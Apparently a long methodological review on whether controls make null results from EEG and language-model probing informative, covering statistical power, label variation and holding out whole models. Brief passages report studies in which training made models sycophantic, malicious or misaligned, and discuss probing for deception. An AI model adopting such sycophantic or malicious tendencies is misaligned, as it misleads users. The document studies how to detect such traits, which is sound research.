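Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, give a clear example of controls that pass while the null result remains uninformative. In part of the study, they examined whether EEG tracks how individual listeners feel about music. Thirty-one people had heard 12-second excerpts and rated each on eight scales. The researchers tested each scale separately in each listener, for a total of 248 tests. Nine were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.4 expected by chance, and none survived correction for multiple comparisons.

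Zhang and Yao took more care than most to show that this failure meant something. They tested whether each listener's EEG could predict where in the session a trial came, which should be possible because electrode contact and alertness drift over time. Twenty-nine of the 31 listeners passed. Removing the electrical traces of eye movements strengthened this control, raising the average correlation from 0.401 to 0.573, but reduced the number of nominally significant links with the ratings from 13 to 9. The analysis had become more sensitive yet found fewer links, as one would expect if none were real.

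Zhang and Yao then calculated the power of the individual tests. Each listener had rated only about 30 excerpts. In simulated data with the same statistical structure as the real recordings, tests with 30 trials detected a correlation of 0.40 only 10 to 13% of the time, and detected a correlation of 0.20 about as often as they produced false positives. For 80% power, each listener would have needed 314 trials to detect a correlation of 0.40 and 1,364 to detect one of 0.20. Zhang and Yao write that a null with passing controls "can still be a negative result about nothing at all", and they conclude that the individual tests were uninformative about correlations below roughly 0.5.

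They confirmed the problem with an effect that certainly exists, the brain's response to a tone. In a separate group of 75 people who each heard about 240 tones, they detected the response in 72 (96%). When they used only 30 of those tones per person, they detected it in 53%. A control with a strong effect can therefore pass at 30 trials when a weaker effect has little chance of being detected.

This study needed more trials because its question concerned changes within each listener. A trait study with the same problem would need more people, and longer recordings would help only by making each person's measurements less noisy. In both cases, what matters is the number of independent examples of the target. The Tartu control and the Tartu trait analysis each had 289, but the control needed far fewer.

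### Why an easy control is still worth running

Defenders of the favourable view can accept this and still insist on the eye-state check, because gross faults are common enough to matter and, without a control, look the same as an absent trait. Zhang and Yao found two such faults in one project. None of the 94 people in a skin-conductance dataset passed both of the controls that Zhang and Yao had chosen in advance, so they withdrew the analysis instead of reporting a null. In the music recordings, the published key linking event codes to sound files did not work, so they dropped the question of how the sounds themselves affected the EEG.

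The arithmetic supports the defence when faults are likely. If the chance of a broken pipeline is 50% instead of 20%, a passed control raises the likelihood ratio at r = 0.3 from 1.7 to 5.9. A new laboratory, an unfamiliar dataset or freshly written code could justify that much doubt. Running the control takes little effort, and a failed control keeps the researcher from publishing an uninformative null result.

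A failed control needs checking too. One of Zhang and Yao's controls, the brain's response to the start of a sound, failed at first because they had looked in the first 300 milliseconds and the response peaked at 452. If they had followed their rule to stop when any control failed, they would have discarded usable data. They now recommend that whenever a study of this kind reports a null, researchers calculate statistical power alongside the controls, using the actual measurements rather than a conventional effect size.

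How much the low statistical power matters also depends on the claim. An employer who wants to select extraverts from a two-minute EEG would gain almost nothing from a correlation of 0.1, which would classify people correctly 53% of the time. The Tartu null result is useful for that purpose because the study had a good chance of detecting anything much stronger than 0.3. A neuroscientist who wants to know whether extraversion leaves any trace in the resting brain needs evidence about correlations of 0.1 and below, and the Tartu study provides very little, with or without its control.

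## The view that the same control can validate probes of language models

The case for a positive control is stronger for language models than for EEG, because the control can be both easier to run and stricter. Once a researcher has collected a model's activations, training a second probe on them takes very little work. The researcher can also build a known target into the same texts that carry the trait labels, whereas the Tartu team needed a separate eyes-closed recording for its control.

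### Faults that leave no error message

Suppose a language model writes 400 answers to everyday questions, raters label half of them cautious and half not, and a linear probe trained on the activations has an AUROC of 0.51. The script may have read the wrong token, or a layer where caution is hard to detect. Programs that process texts in batches usually pad the shorter ones with dummy tokens, so the last position of a short answer may hold only padding. If the script sorted the answers by length to save time but left the labels in their original order, most answers now have another answer's label.

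Scaling is a subtler problem. Researchers usually train probes with regularisation, which penalises large weights to limit overfitting. A small activation needs a large weight to influence the probe's score, so unless the researcher first puts all the activations on the same scale, the penalty may suppress the ones that carry the trait.

These faults don't crash the program, but a known target run through the same code would usually fail too. One such mistake appears in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, where Sadasivan (2026) trained a small model in habits such as checking its own work and at first measured a gain of 15.3 points on a coding test. The test had cut off answers at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the gain became a loss of 8.0 points.

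A language-model control can also reveal a mix-up in the trait labels, which the eye-state control would not have revealed. If a researcher keeps the control labels in the same file as the trait labels, any step that scrambles the rows scrambles both sets of labels, so the control fails too.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) used a positive control to defend a null result about language models' self-reports, rather than about a trait. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight models as they ran and asked them whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance, and in 11,216 paired trials on two of them the reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007. To check that the prompts and scoring could register a correct report, Ferrara trained a copy of one model to detect such changes and put it through the same pipeline. The copy correctly identified all 100 altered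 runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though it had not been trained on those alterations. A linear probe also detected the alterations in the two models from the paired trials, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, so information about the alterations was present in both models.

The trained copy performed almost perfectly, which makes it as easy a control as eye state. It showed that the pipeline worked, but not that the test could detect a faint ability. For that, Ferrara relied on the number of trials and an equivalence test, which showed that the data allowed only an effect of less than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC.

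### A null result that lacked a control

Nobody appears to have published a null result from probing a language model for a trait together with a positive control, although little-known examples may exist. Sadasivan's work comes closest. It reports a null result for four dispositions but doesn't include a target known to be readable as a control.

The model, Google's small Gemma 4 E2B, answered questions about French cooking. A second model judged whether each answer hedged appropriately, taught the reader well, checked itself and was complete. Sadasivan trained probes on 100 answers, using last-layer activations at the final token, and tested them on 193 new ones. The AUROCs were 0.515, 0.439, 0.518 and 0.442.

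Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use a standard formula for how far an AUROC strays from 0.5 by luck. With n₊ test examples in one class and n₋ in the other, the standard deviation is

√[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)]

For Sadasivan's four targets, the standard deviation under chance is between 0.043 and 0.049, so every score lies within 1.4 standard deviations of chance. Chance therefore explains the scores below 0.5 as well as Sadasivan's interpretation, which is that the probes had picked up topic or length. The test was also small, so a probe would have needed a true AUROC of about 0.61 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level.

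Sadasivan explains the null result by proposing that the activations at the final token reflect that the model has finished a confident answer, and contain little information about the answer's content. A positive control could have tested this, for example by using the same probe to distinguish answers about sauces from answers about knife technique. If the probe had failed, that would have suggested that the final token of the last layer was a poor place to look for anything. If it had succeeded, that would have counted against Sadasivan's explanation and made the null results for the dispositions somewhat more credible.

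Sadasivan ran a fifth probe, for factual accuracy, which scored 0.480. It cannot serve as a positive control because it was not known whether factual accuracy was readable at that position.

### How to run the control

A control that a researcher adds after seeing a null result is open to suspicion, because it is easy to keep trying targets until one works. A sound procedure has these steps:

1. Freeze the pipeline. Before looking at any scores, write down the model, layers, token position, scaling, classifier, penalties to try and cross-validation folds. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, shows how far this can go. In that experiment on how language models turn theories into code, Panossian sealed the methods and 27 success criteria with public timestamps before drawing the random assignments. The result was null, and anyone can check that the criteria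 came first.
2. Choose the control and its pass mark. To catch partial faults, take the pass mark from scores that other researchers have reported for the same target. Decide too what each outcome will mean. The plan in *Excess Separability* is to report the probe's detection limit as the main finding if the limit turns out too high for practical use.
3. Keep the control labels with the trait labels, and attach them to the same texts where possible.
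4. Match the sample size and class balance. If the trait probe has 400 texts, 120 of them "high", the control should have the same numbers. Texts that share a template should stay in the same fold for both targets, because otherwise a probe can succeed by recognising the template.
5. Use the same layers and tuning budget. If the trait probe may choose among 32 layers and five penalties, the control probe gets the same choice.
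6. Report both scores at every layer, with the range expected from chance. For 400 balanced texts the formula gives about 0.44 to 0.56. Hai and Li found that cross-validation made the true spread 1.17 to 1.31 times wider, and they allow for a factor of 1.4, which gives about 0.42 to 0.58.

The fifth step doesn't specify which penalty the control should use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gave each control probe the penalty chosen for the matching real probe. Those were negative controls, but a positive control can also reuse the trait probe's penalty, which tests whether that penalty was too strong. Choosing a separate penalty for the control tests the search for a penalty instead. Both versions take little enough compute to be practical.

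### Choosing the known target

The language of a text is the target a probe is most certain to be able to decode. English and French answers differ in nearly every word, so a probe that cannot tell them apart has a serious fault. But this target may be too easy to reveal other faults. Hai and Li tested probes on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", with similar pairs for race, religion and age. In six models, all 24 probes had an AUROC of 1.000. In the two models where they tried every layer, the score was close to 1 at every depth, so a target this easy would not expose a badly chosen layer.

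Hai and Li then made the task harder by mixing in sentences that gave no clue to the label. If a share α of the texts carries a marker that the probe reads perfectly, the best possible score is

AUROC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2

The probe can rank a pair of texts correctly if at least one has a marker, and otherwise it can only guess. With markers in 30% of the texts, the highest possible score is 0.755, and the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73. The choice of layer now mattered, since the last layer was never the best and choosing a better one raised the score by 0.9 to 6.0 points.

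Dilution therefore lets a researcher set the difficulty of a control. With markers in 10% of texts, the score is limited to 0.595, about what a weak trait might produce. But the diluted control gets its score from a strong signal in a few texts, while a trait may have a weak signal in all of them.

A text's topic is nearly as easy to decode as its language. *Psychological Concept Neurons* reports on probes trained to identify which Big Five trait a questionnaire item concerned. Their accuracy was already high a fifth of the way through the models and stayed high to the end. The paper suggests that common vocabulary and evaluative language account for much of this accuracy. Sentiment is harder to decode because a positive review and a negative one can share most of their words, but a probe can still classify many reviews correctly from words such as "awful".

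The truth of a statement depends less on vocabulary. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" differ by one word, and neither country's name generally indicates falsehood. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports that probes trained on 1,600 true and false statements reached AUROCs on new statements of 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama 3.3 70B. These scores are high enough to make truth a dependable control and low enough for a partial fault to show. On one group of retrained models, the same probes scored 0.964 without a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) but between 0.834 and 0.874 with one, so a trait probe that uses a system prompt needs a control that uses it too.

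An assigned persona, like the characters that Frising and Balcells used, is the control most similar in content to a trait. The researcher knows the persona is present because the prompt assigned it, but the prompt also describes it in words that the model has just processed.

### Why control tasks do not fill the gap

The "control task" used in probing research is easy to confuse with a positive control. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave this name to the random-label test that Belinkov describes. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

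A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% accurate on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call this difference the probe's selectivity, which here is 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real tags and 92.8% accurate on the random ones, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. The network's success on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network is so good at memorising.

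Control tasks are thus negative controls. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used them to show that six apparent successes were shortcuts. Selectivity is of little use in interpreting a null result. A probe that scores 51% on the trait and 50% on random labels has a selectivity of one point whether the trait is absent or the code is broken.

Hewitt and Liang's version does partly serve as a positive control, since 71.2% accuracy on random tags is possible only if the pipeline can recover the identity of each word. Many later studies instead shuffle the labels across examples, which removes this check because a working pipeline and a broken one then both score at chance.

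Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used three such safeguards. They gave five language models stories in which somebody causes harm, and probed for things such as whether a character had acted intentionally, had a duty to prevent the harm, or could have foreseen it. They compared their probes with probes trained on shuffled labels, probes given only 64 random combinations of the activations, and a classifier using only weighted word counts from the story. The real probes beat the shuffled-label probes in all five models and generally beat the random-combination probes. In the three larger models, they also beat the word-count classifier at most layers.

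These comparisons make the successes more believable, but they cannot explain the weaker results for foreknowledge, especially in the two smallest models. The probes for intention are more useful for this because they used the same code, stories and token position, and their accuracy approached 90% in the larger models. A weak score for foreknowledge in one of those larger models is therefore unlikely to come from a broken pipeline.

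Some researchers outside language modelling routinely run both kinds of control. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analysing DNA sequences, repeats each analysis with shuffled labels and then with artificial labels that depend on five known features. Its developers treat a null result as informative only if the analysis recovers an artificial effect of comparable size.

### When a positive control fails

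A positive control is useful only if its failure changes what researchers conclude. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of how scientists, human or automated, decide to accept a claim, reports positive controls that worked in two settings and failed in two others.

The study begins with negative controls. One test of a simplified model of a physical system is whether it predicts its own future. A model that sets everything to zero does this perfectly, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. The researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's activations into thousands of features. People often name a feature after the word that tends to accompany it. To test whether such names reflect what the features do, the researchers used ablation: they removed a feature's contribution and checked whether the language model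 got worse at predicting that word in particular.

The study covered 405 features from two layers in each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Ablation supported the names of 45% of the features, but only 0.5% of comparison features that were equally active and had a different name. The names of the other 55% may be misleading, or the test may have missed real effects.

As a control, the researchers ablated directions that should matter to the model's predictions. For each word, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most affect the model's score for that word. Ablating this direction should harm the prediction of that word more than the prediction of other words. They accepted the control only in settings where the opposite happened less than 10% of the time.

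| Model and layer | Known directions detected | Known directions with the opposite effect | Named features supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% |

In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the known directions but supported only 40% of the named features. Most of the unsupported features there probably lack an effect as strong as the controls had. In Pythia-410M, the controls failed, so the researchers could not tell whether a feature without support was a false negative.

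The third row also shows that a control can fail even when the test is sensitive. At that layer, ablation supported 42% of the named features but only 7% of the known directions. The test could evidently detect effects, but the control failed because removing the calculated direction did not do what the researchers expected. They also note that the 90% figure may be too high, because they used the same score to decide which controls were valid and to count how many the test detected.

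Another experiment shows a limit to what even a valid control can prove. The researchers activated features in places where they were normally inactive and tested whether this improved prediction of the named word. Of the 222 features that had failed the ablation test across all four settings, 100 passed this one. Concluding from the failed ablation tests that these features had no effect would have been wrong for nearly half of them.

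The same team abandoned a separate audit because a positive control failed. They wanted to check a tool that tracks changes of approach in a model's reasoning, but their hardware could run only a smaller model than the one the tool's developers used. For the control, they joined two complete solutions to the same problem, which the tool should have registered as a fresh start. The AUROC was 0.39, below chance, so they reported the audit as inconclusive.

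The researchers who studied protein models ran two positive controls, one harder than the other. The easier one compared a layer with itself and could fail only if the code was broken. The harder one compared neighbouring layers, which are related but not identical. A trait probe could use a similar pair of controls, decoding the language of the text to check the code and decoding truth or a diluted marker as the harder test. If only the harder test fails, the code probably works but the method is too insensitive to support a null result.

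### Can the probe read the control from the wording?

Critics can object that most of these targets are visible in the text, so a probe may succeed by picking up particular words. That success would be weak evidence that the probe can detect a disposition the model never puts into words. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) reports that removing textual evidence of a behaviour lowered probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. In one test in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a linear direction perfectly separated two versions of a text at every layer, although only the wording differed.

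Despite the objection, an easy textual control detects most pipeline faults. Scrambled labels and filler tokens, for example, would ruin even a probe that relies on wording. The objection matters for the choice of layer, and for any claim that the probe is sensitive to something deeper than vocabulary.

Researchers can meet part of the objection by choosing a target that simpler methods cannot read. Yu and colleagues' intention labels are a good candidate, because in the larger models the probes beat a classifier that saw only word counts, even though many of the test stories were of a type absent from training. Researchers can check for other surface cues in a similar way. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) addresses the concern that its probe was measuring prompt length by removing the part of each activation that length could predict,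 and by testing how well length alone predicted correctness.

Rewording the sentences also helps. When Hai and Li had another language model paraphrase theirs, the AUROC stayed at 0.984 or above, but the distance between the two classes fell by about half. The fixed sentence patterns had made the target look much easier than it was.

Even a control that passes all these checks is based on something the text expresses, such as a character's intention or the truth of a claim. The text may not express a model's own disposition until a situation elicits it, and no control of this kind can show that a probe would detect the disposition before then.

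## Does the trait vary in the data the probe sees?

The Tartu team compared 289 people, some more extraverted than others. A researcher probing a language model usually has one model and many inputs, which is like recording one volunteer 400 times. The volunteer is equally extraverted in every recording, so no analysis of them can find what distinguishes extraverts from introverts. An eye-state control would still pass, because the volunteer can open and close their eyes between recordings. Similarly, a probe can easily distinguish English inputs from French ones even though the model's own lasting traits stay the same.

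### Why no probe can decode a constant label

Mutual information measures how much the activations X reveal about the label Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y), the entropy of the label, is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If every input has the same label, both terms are zero and no probe can extract any information about it. If half of the texts are French, H(Y) is one bit, so a control probe for whether a text is French can extract up to one bit.

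Most software gives an error when every training label is the same, so a researcher would soon notice a constant label. Noise in the labels makes it harder to notice that the trait itself doesn't vary. Suppose a researcher gives one model an extraversion questionnaire 400 times, with small changes of wording and some random sampling of answers, and splits the results at the median. This produces 200 "high" and 200 "low" labels for the same model. If the scores differ only because of the sampling, the activations from before each answer contain no information about the difference. If they differ because of the wording, a successful probe has detected the wording. Neither result would show how extraverted the model is.

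Labels that hardly vary cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose a model gives a deceptive answer to 4 prompts out of 400. By the formula that Hai and Li use, chance alone would produce an AUROC between about 0.22 and 0.78 in 95% of attempts. For a language control with 200 texts in each class, that range is 0.44 to 0.56, so the control could pass easily on data that contain almost no information about deception.

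This objection doesn't apply to Sadasivan's null result, because the labels varied from answer to answer. But those labels described individual answers rather than the model's general tendency to hedge.

### What personality probes have decoded

Published successes fit the constant-label argument, because their labels mostly vary with the prompt or the text.

In the study by Frising and Balcells, the trait scores used as labels belong to assigned personas, and they vary between inputs because each prompt contains a different fictional character's self-description. The researchers collected activations on ten questions, averaged them over the characters with the same score on a trait, and used linear regression to find a direction that tracked the score. These directions also separated adjectives typical of the high end of each trait from those typical of the low end, most clearly in the middle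 to late layers.

The self-descriptions contain a lot of information about the character. When the researchers showed Tony Soprano's to ChatGPT-5, its top guess for the character was correct, with a stated confidence of 95%. The researchers also used the directions for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, but the prompt had a stronger effect. Steering changed which statements about extraversion the model picked to describe itself, but it had no observable effect when the prompt already described an extravert.

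Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) also used assigned personas as labels in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*. They instructed 11 open models to answer questions as a neurotic, an extraverted or an agreeable person, and trained a linear probe at each layer to recover which instruction the model had received. Their data covered 1,600 topics, with all three personalities for each. They scored the probes by V-information, a version of mutual information that counts only what a given kind of classifier can extract. With three equally common labels, the maximum is ln 3, about 1.0986. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 1.0982 over layers 12 to 15, and every model reached at least 96% of the maximum in its best group of layers. These scores show that the probes could almost perfectly recover an instruction given in the prompt.

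*From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) applies trait labels to pieces of text. For each Big Five trait, the researchers had a language model write 500 pairs of short reactions, one typical of people high on the trait and the other typical of people low on it. Both reactions in a pair responded to the same situation, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising the situation. The researchers then searched an 8-billion-parameter model for sparse-autoencoder features that were active more often for one kind of reaction. The feature they chose for extraversion was active for 429 of the 500 extraverted reactions and 110 of the 500 introverted ones. After they paraphrased all the texts, a classifier that answered "high" whenever the chosen feature was active would have had an accuracy ranging from 60% for openness to 83% for conscientiousness.

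Zhang and colleagues also steered the model with these features while it gave advice in a separate set of situations. Without steering, it chose the extraverted option 45% of the time. Steering raised this to 66% or lowered it to 40%, depending on the direction. Steering for openness had little effect (54% and 52%, against 52% without steering). The extraversion feature can therefore influence the model's behavior, but its activity while the model reads about an extravert doesn't show how extraverted the model is without steering.

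Probes can decode a user's apparent personality. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three models write messages from imaginary users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous", then trained probes to predict whether the writer was warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. The probes were 80 to 90% accurate for warmth and 75 to 85% for competence. When they asked the same models for their impression of the user, the answers were little better than guesses. A probe that detects warmth may therefore be detecting the user's warmth rather than the model's.

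Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) comes closest to measuring the model itself. From a description of a trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), the method generates prompts that bring out opposite behaviours. The persona vector is the difference between the model's activations in the two kinds of response. At this stage, the label describes the prompted responses rather than the model. But Anthropic also used the vectors to track two small open models through further training, some of it on flawed data such as wrong answers to maths problems. Some of this training made the models more sycophantic, more malicious or more inclined to make things up. How strongly a dataset activated a vector helped to predict which trait it would produce. The model before training and the model after it are in effect two models with different lasting tendencies, so the trait does vary here.

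### Does playing a character change what the model represents as true?

Success with assigned personas would be stronger evidence about a model's own traits if playing a character changed the model more deeply. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether it changes a model's beliefs. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past and collected false statements that each character would have believed. Charles Darwin, for instance, would have believed that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the ether. For comparison, they wrote other false statements on the same topics, which the character would have rejected.

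A linear probe was trained on 800 true and 800 false statements, then scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. If the model represented the ether as real when it played Darwin, the probe's score for the statement about light should move towards 1.

Fine-tuning (further training) on 300 answers in character barely changed the model's representation of truth. The model then identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 in that representation. When the researchers challenged one of these beliefs, the model stood by it 14% of the time. Prompting alone also changed the representation very little, although the model identified itself as the character every time.

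Other kinds of training had larger effects. A more intensive method of character training raised the false beliefs by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, here harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in many other areas. False statements that denied historical atrocities or praised their perpetrators rose by 0.28.

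During role-play, statements the character would have believed scored somewhat higher than matched statements it would have rejected. This held for all 15 characters when the researchers used prompts to set the role. But the direction that best separated the two groups of statements was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction, so the model seems to represent what the character would say separately from what is true. A probe trained on assigned personas could therefore succeed by detecting what the character would say, yet be useless for detecting anything the model represents regardless of its role.

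The evidence is indirect, since a belief about the ether is not a personality trait. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that their probes may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement sounds. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an assigned persona as a matched control for a model's default tendencies, even when the two produce very similar answers.

### Dispositions that vary from one input to the next

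A researcher can study a model's own dispositions without comparing it to other models, as long as the question is how the model responds to different inputs. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this for preferences between tasks in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and let the models choose which to complete. The researchers used these choices to calculate a score, called a utility, for each of 6,000 tasks. The prompts assigned no persona, so the choices were those of the default assistant.

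A linear probe then predicted the utility of new tasks from the model's activations. The correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers trained the probe without a whole topic, such as mathematics, and tested it on that topic, the overall correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. Probes trained on a separate text-encoding model did worse, so the wording of the tasks probably doesn't account for the whole result. In Gemma, steering one task up and the other down along the probe's direction changed how often the model chose the favoured task from about 1% to about 99%.

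Here the label describes the model and varies from task to task. A control that varies by input, such as language or topic, suits this design. If the probe had failed on the trait but passed such a control, the failure would have been some evidence that the trait was absent.

But the design can't measure a model's overall level of enthusiasm, which is the part of its preferences most like a trait, because choices between pairs reveal only differences in utility. A model that is keen on every task and one that is reluctant about every task could make the same choices, and the researchers would calculate the same utilities for both.

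The default assistant may also not be perfectly constant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a direction in activation space associated with the default persona, and finds that a model's position along it can drift during certain kinds of conversation. A probe could detect this drift within one model. But the drift is more like a change in mood than a stable trait, so failing to detect it would not show whether the model's usual position differs from that of other models.

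### Ten models supply ten labels

To study a trait the way the Tartu team did, a researcher has to compare models. Suppose ten models, five of them cautious and five not, each answer the same 400 prompts. This gives 4,000 activation vectors but only ten trait labels, one per model, and using more prompts wouldn't increase the number of labels.

The fair test is to hold out whole models. The researcher trains the probe on nine models, uses its average score over the 400 prompts to classify the tenth, and repeats this until each model has been held out once. A probe with a 50% chance of classifying each model correctly would get at least eight right 5.5% of the time (56/1,024) and at least nine right 1.1% of the time (11/1,024). A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires at least nine correct out of ten. The table shows how often a probe would pass, given its true accuracy on new models.

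| Number of models | Correct answers needed | Power at 60% accuracy | Power at 80% accuracy | Power at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 38% | 74% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| 40 | 26 | 32% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 160 | 91 | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, the weakest correlation the Tartu study could reliably have detected. With ten models, a probe with that accuracy would almost always give a null result. These figures assume the models are independent examples, which is optimistic if several come from the same developer.

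Holding out one model at a time can also push the score below chance. If five of ten models are cautious, removing one of them leaves four cautious models and five others in the training set. A probe that finds no signal tends to predict the larger class, so it wrongly labels the held-out model "not cautious". The reverse happens when one of the other five is held out, so the probe could get all ten wrong. Giving the two classes equal weight in training, or holding out one model from each class together, avoids this.

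Success with ten models would also be hard to interpret. Models differ in developer, size, age, training data and much else. Out of 100 yes-or-no attributes unrelated to caution, about two would be expected to match the caution labels, or their exact reverse, in at least nine of the ten models by chance. A probe that had learned one of these attributes would appear to have decoded caution.

### How a probe can succeed by recognising the model

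A far worse error is to shuffle the 4,000 vectors and split them at random, so that vectors from every model fall in both the training set and the test set. Each model's activations form their own cluster. With thousands of activations per vector, a flat boundary can usually separate any five of the ten clusters from the other five. The probe can then label each test vector by the model it came from, and would score close to 100% even if the researcher had assigned the models' trait labels by tossing a coin.

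The usual negative control, which shuffles the labels across individual prompts, can miss a probe that recognises the model instead of the trait. Vectors from the same model get different labels, so recognising the model no longer helps, and the score falls to chance as if the probe were sound. The researcher has to shuffle the labels across whole models, so that all vectors from one model share a label. A high score on those shuffled labels would expose the error.

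Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found a similar confusion in research on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. Several groups had reported predicting from a partly finished run whether an agent would fail. Their predictors often had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, but the groups had usually pooled runs of many different tasks.

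Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how well task difficulty alone predicts failure by scoring each run with its task's failure rate, without using any data from the run itself. In one example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. Scoring the runs 0.1 and 0.9 respectively gives an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 within either task, because all runs of the same task have the same score. In a collection of 80,036 runs, this kind of predictor reached an AUROC of 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks.

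They explain the gap by splitting the pooled score into two parts:

AUROC(pooled) = w × AUROC(within) + (1 − w) × AUROC(between)

Here w is the share of comparisons between a failed and a successful run in which both runs have the same agent and task. It never exceeded 0.16% in the collections with reported values, so the pooled score contained almost no information about individual runs.

If a trait is constant within each model, w is zero. No model has both "high" and "low" labels, so every comparison is between models, and the number and variety of models limit how strong the evidence can be.

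### Lining up the activations of different models

Holding out whole models assumes that a direction learned from some models means the same thing in the others. The same assumption about people is fairly safe in EEG, because the electrodes go in the same places on everyone's head. Unrelated language models have no such shared layout. One may have 4,096 activations per token at each layer and another 8,192, so the same probe weights can't be applied to both. Even if two models are the same size, each starts training from random numbers, so the 17th activation in one has no particular relation to the 17th in the other.

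Suppose two models encode caution equally well, but the second model's activations are a rotation of the first's, a′ = Ra. A probe trained on the first model, with weights w, gives the score w·a on that model and w·Ra on the held-out second model, and these scores may be unrelated. The probe can then fail on the second model even though caution can be decoded from each model's activations.

The researcher could try to estimate R by giving both models the same neutral texts and finding the rotation that best matches their activations. Researchers often subtract each model's average activations first, but if a cautious model differs from others by a constant shift in its activations, this removes the difference the researcher is looking for. Leaving the averages in preserves that difference, along with every other constant difference between the models.

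Fine-tuned variants of one base model ease the problem, because they have the same number of activations and start from the same weights. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their truth probe on several variants and measured the cosine between each new direction and the original. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and, in a space this large, very close to 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.82 for the lightly fine-tuned characters and 0.40 for the intensive character training, and was about 0.58 for emergent misalignment. The directions were still clearly related, but a probe carried over from the base model could lose much of its accuracy on the more heavily trained variants.

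Gilg and colleagues found that their preference probe carried over to several prompted personas. It predicted the choices of an "evil" persona with a correlation of 0.24, although that persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the default assistant's (−0.15). But when they fine-tuned Qwen into a sadistic character, a probe trained on the default assistant predicted almost nothing about the sadist's preferences, and vice versa. Both versions had preferences, so a researcher who saw only the failed transfer could have mistaken a mismatch between the probe and the model for an absent trait.

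Model variants similar enough to share a probe may differ so little in the trait that its label is nearly constant. Light fine-tuning left the truth direction mostly in place but hardly changed which beliefs the model would defend, whereas the intensive training changed both.

### A control that varies between models

A positive control can also vary between models, which gives defenders of such controls a good reply to these objections. The Tartu team built a control of this kind by using only one kind of recording from each participant.

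Suppose a researcher has 40 variants of one base model and wants to know whether a probe can detect how cautious each one is. As a control, the researcher could give the 400 prompts in French to 20 variants chosen at random and in English to the other 20. Each variant then has one language, just as it has one level of caution. The researcher then runs the same analysis as for caution, averaging each variant's activations and holding out whole variants.

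This control can fail where an ordinary language control passes. If the code subtracts each variant's average activations, it removes the difference between the French and English variants, and the score drops to chance. An ordinary control has both languages in every variant, so the subtraction would leave the difference intact and the probe would still succeed. The new control would also fail if directions didn't carry over between variants. A control that trained and tested the probe on a mix of prompts from all the variants could still pass despite that fault.

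French is still easy to detect, so a test of sensitivity needs a subtler target. For example, a researcher could give half of the variants a standing instruction to write slightly more formally. Known, lasting differences would resemble a trait more closely, as sex did in the Tartu preprint. The models that Ju and colleagues probed include four pairs in which only one version has had instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. A researcher could also train a known tendency into half of the variants.

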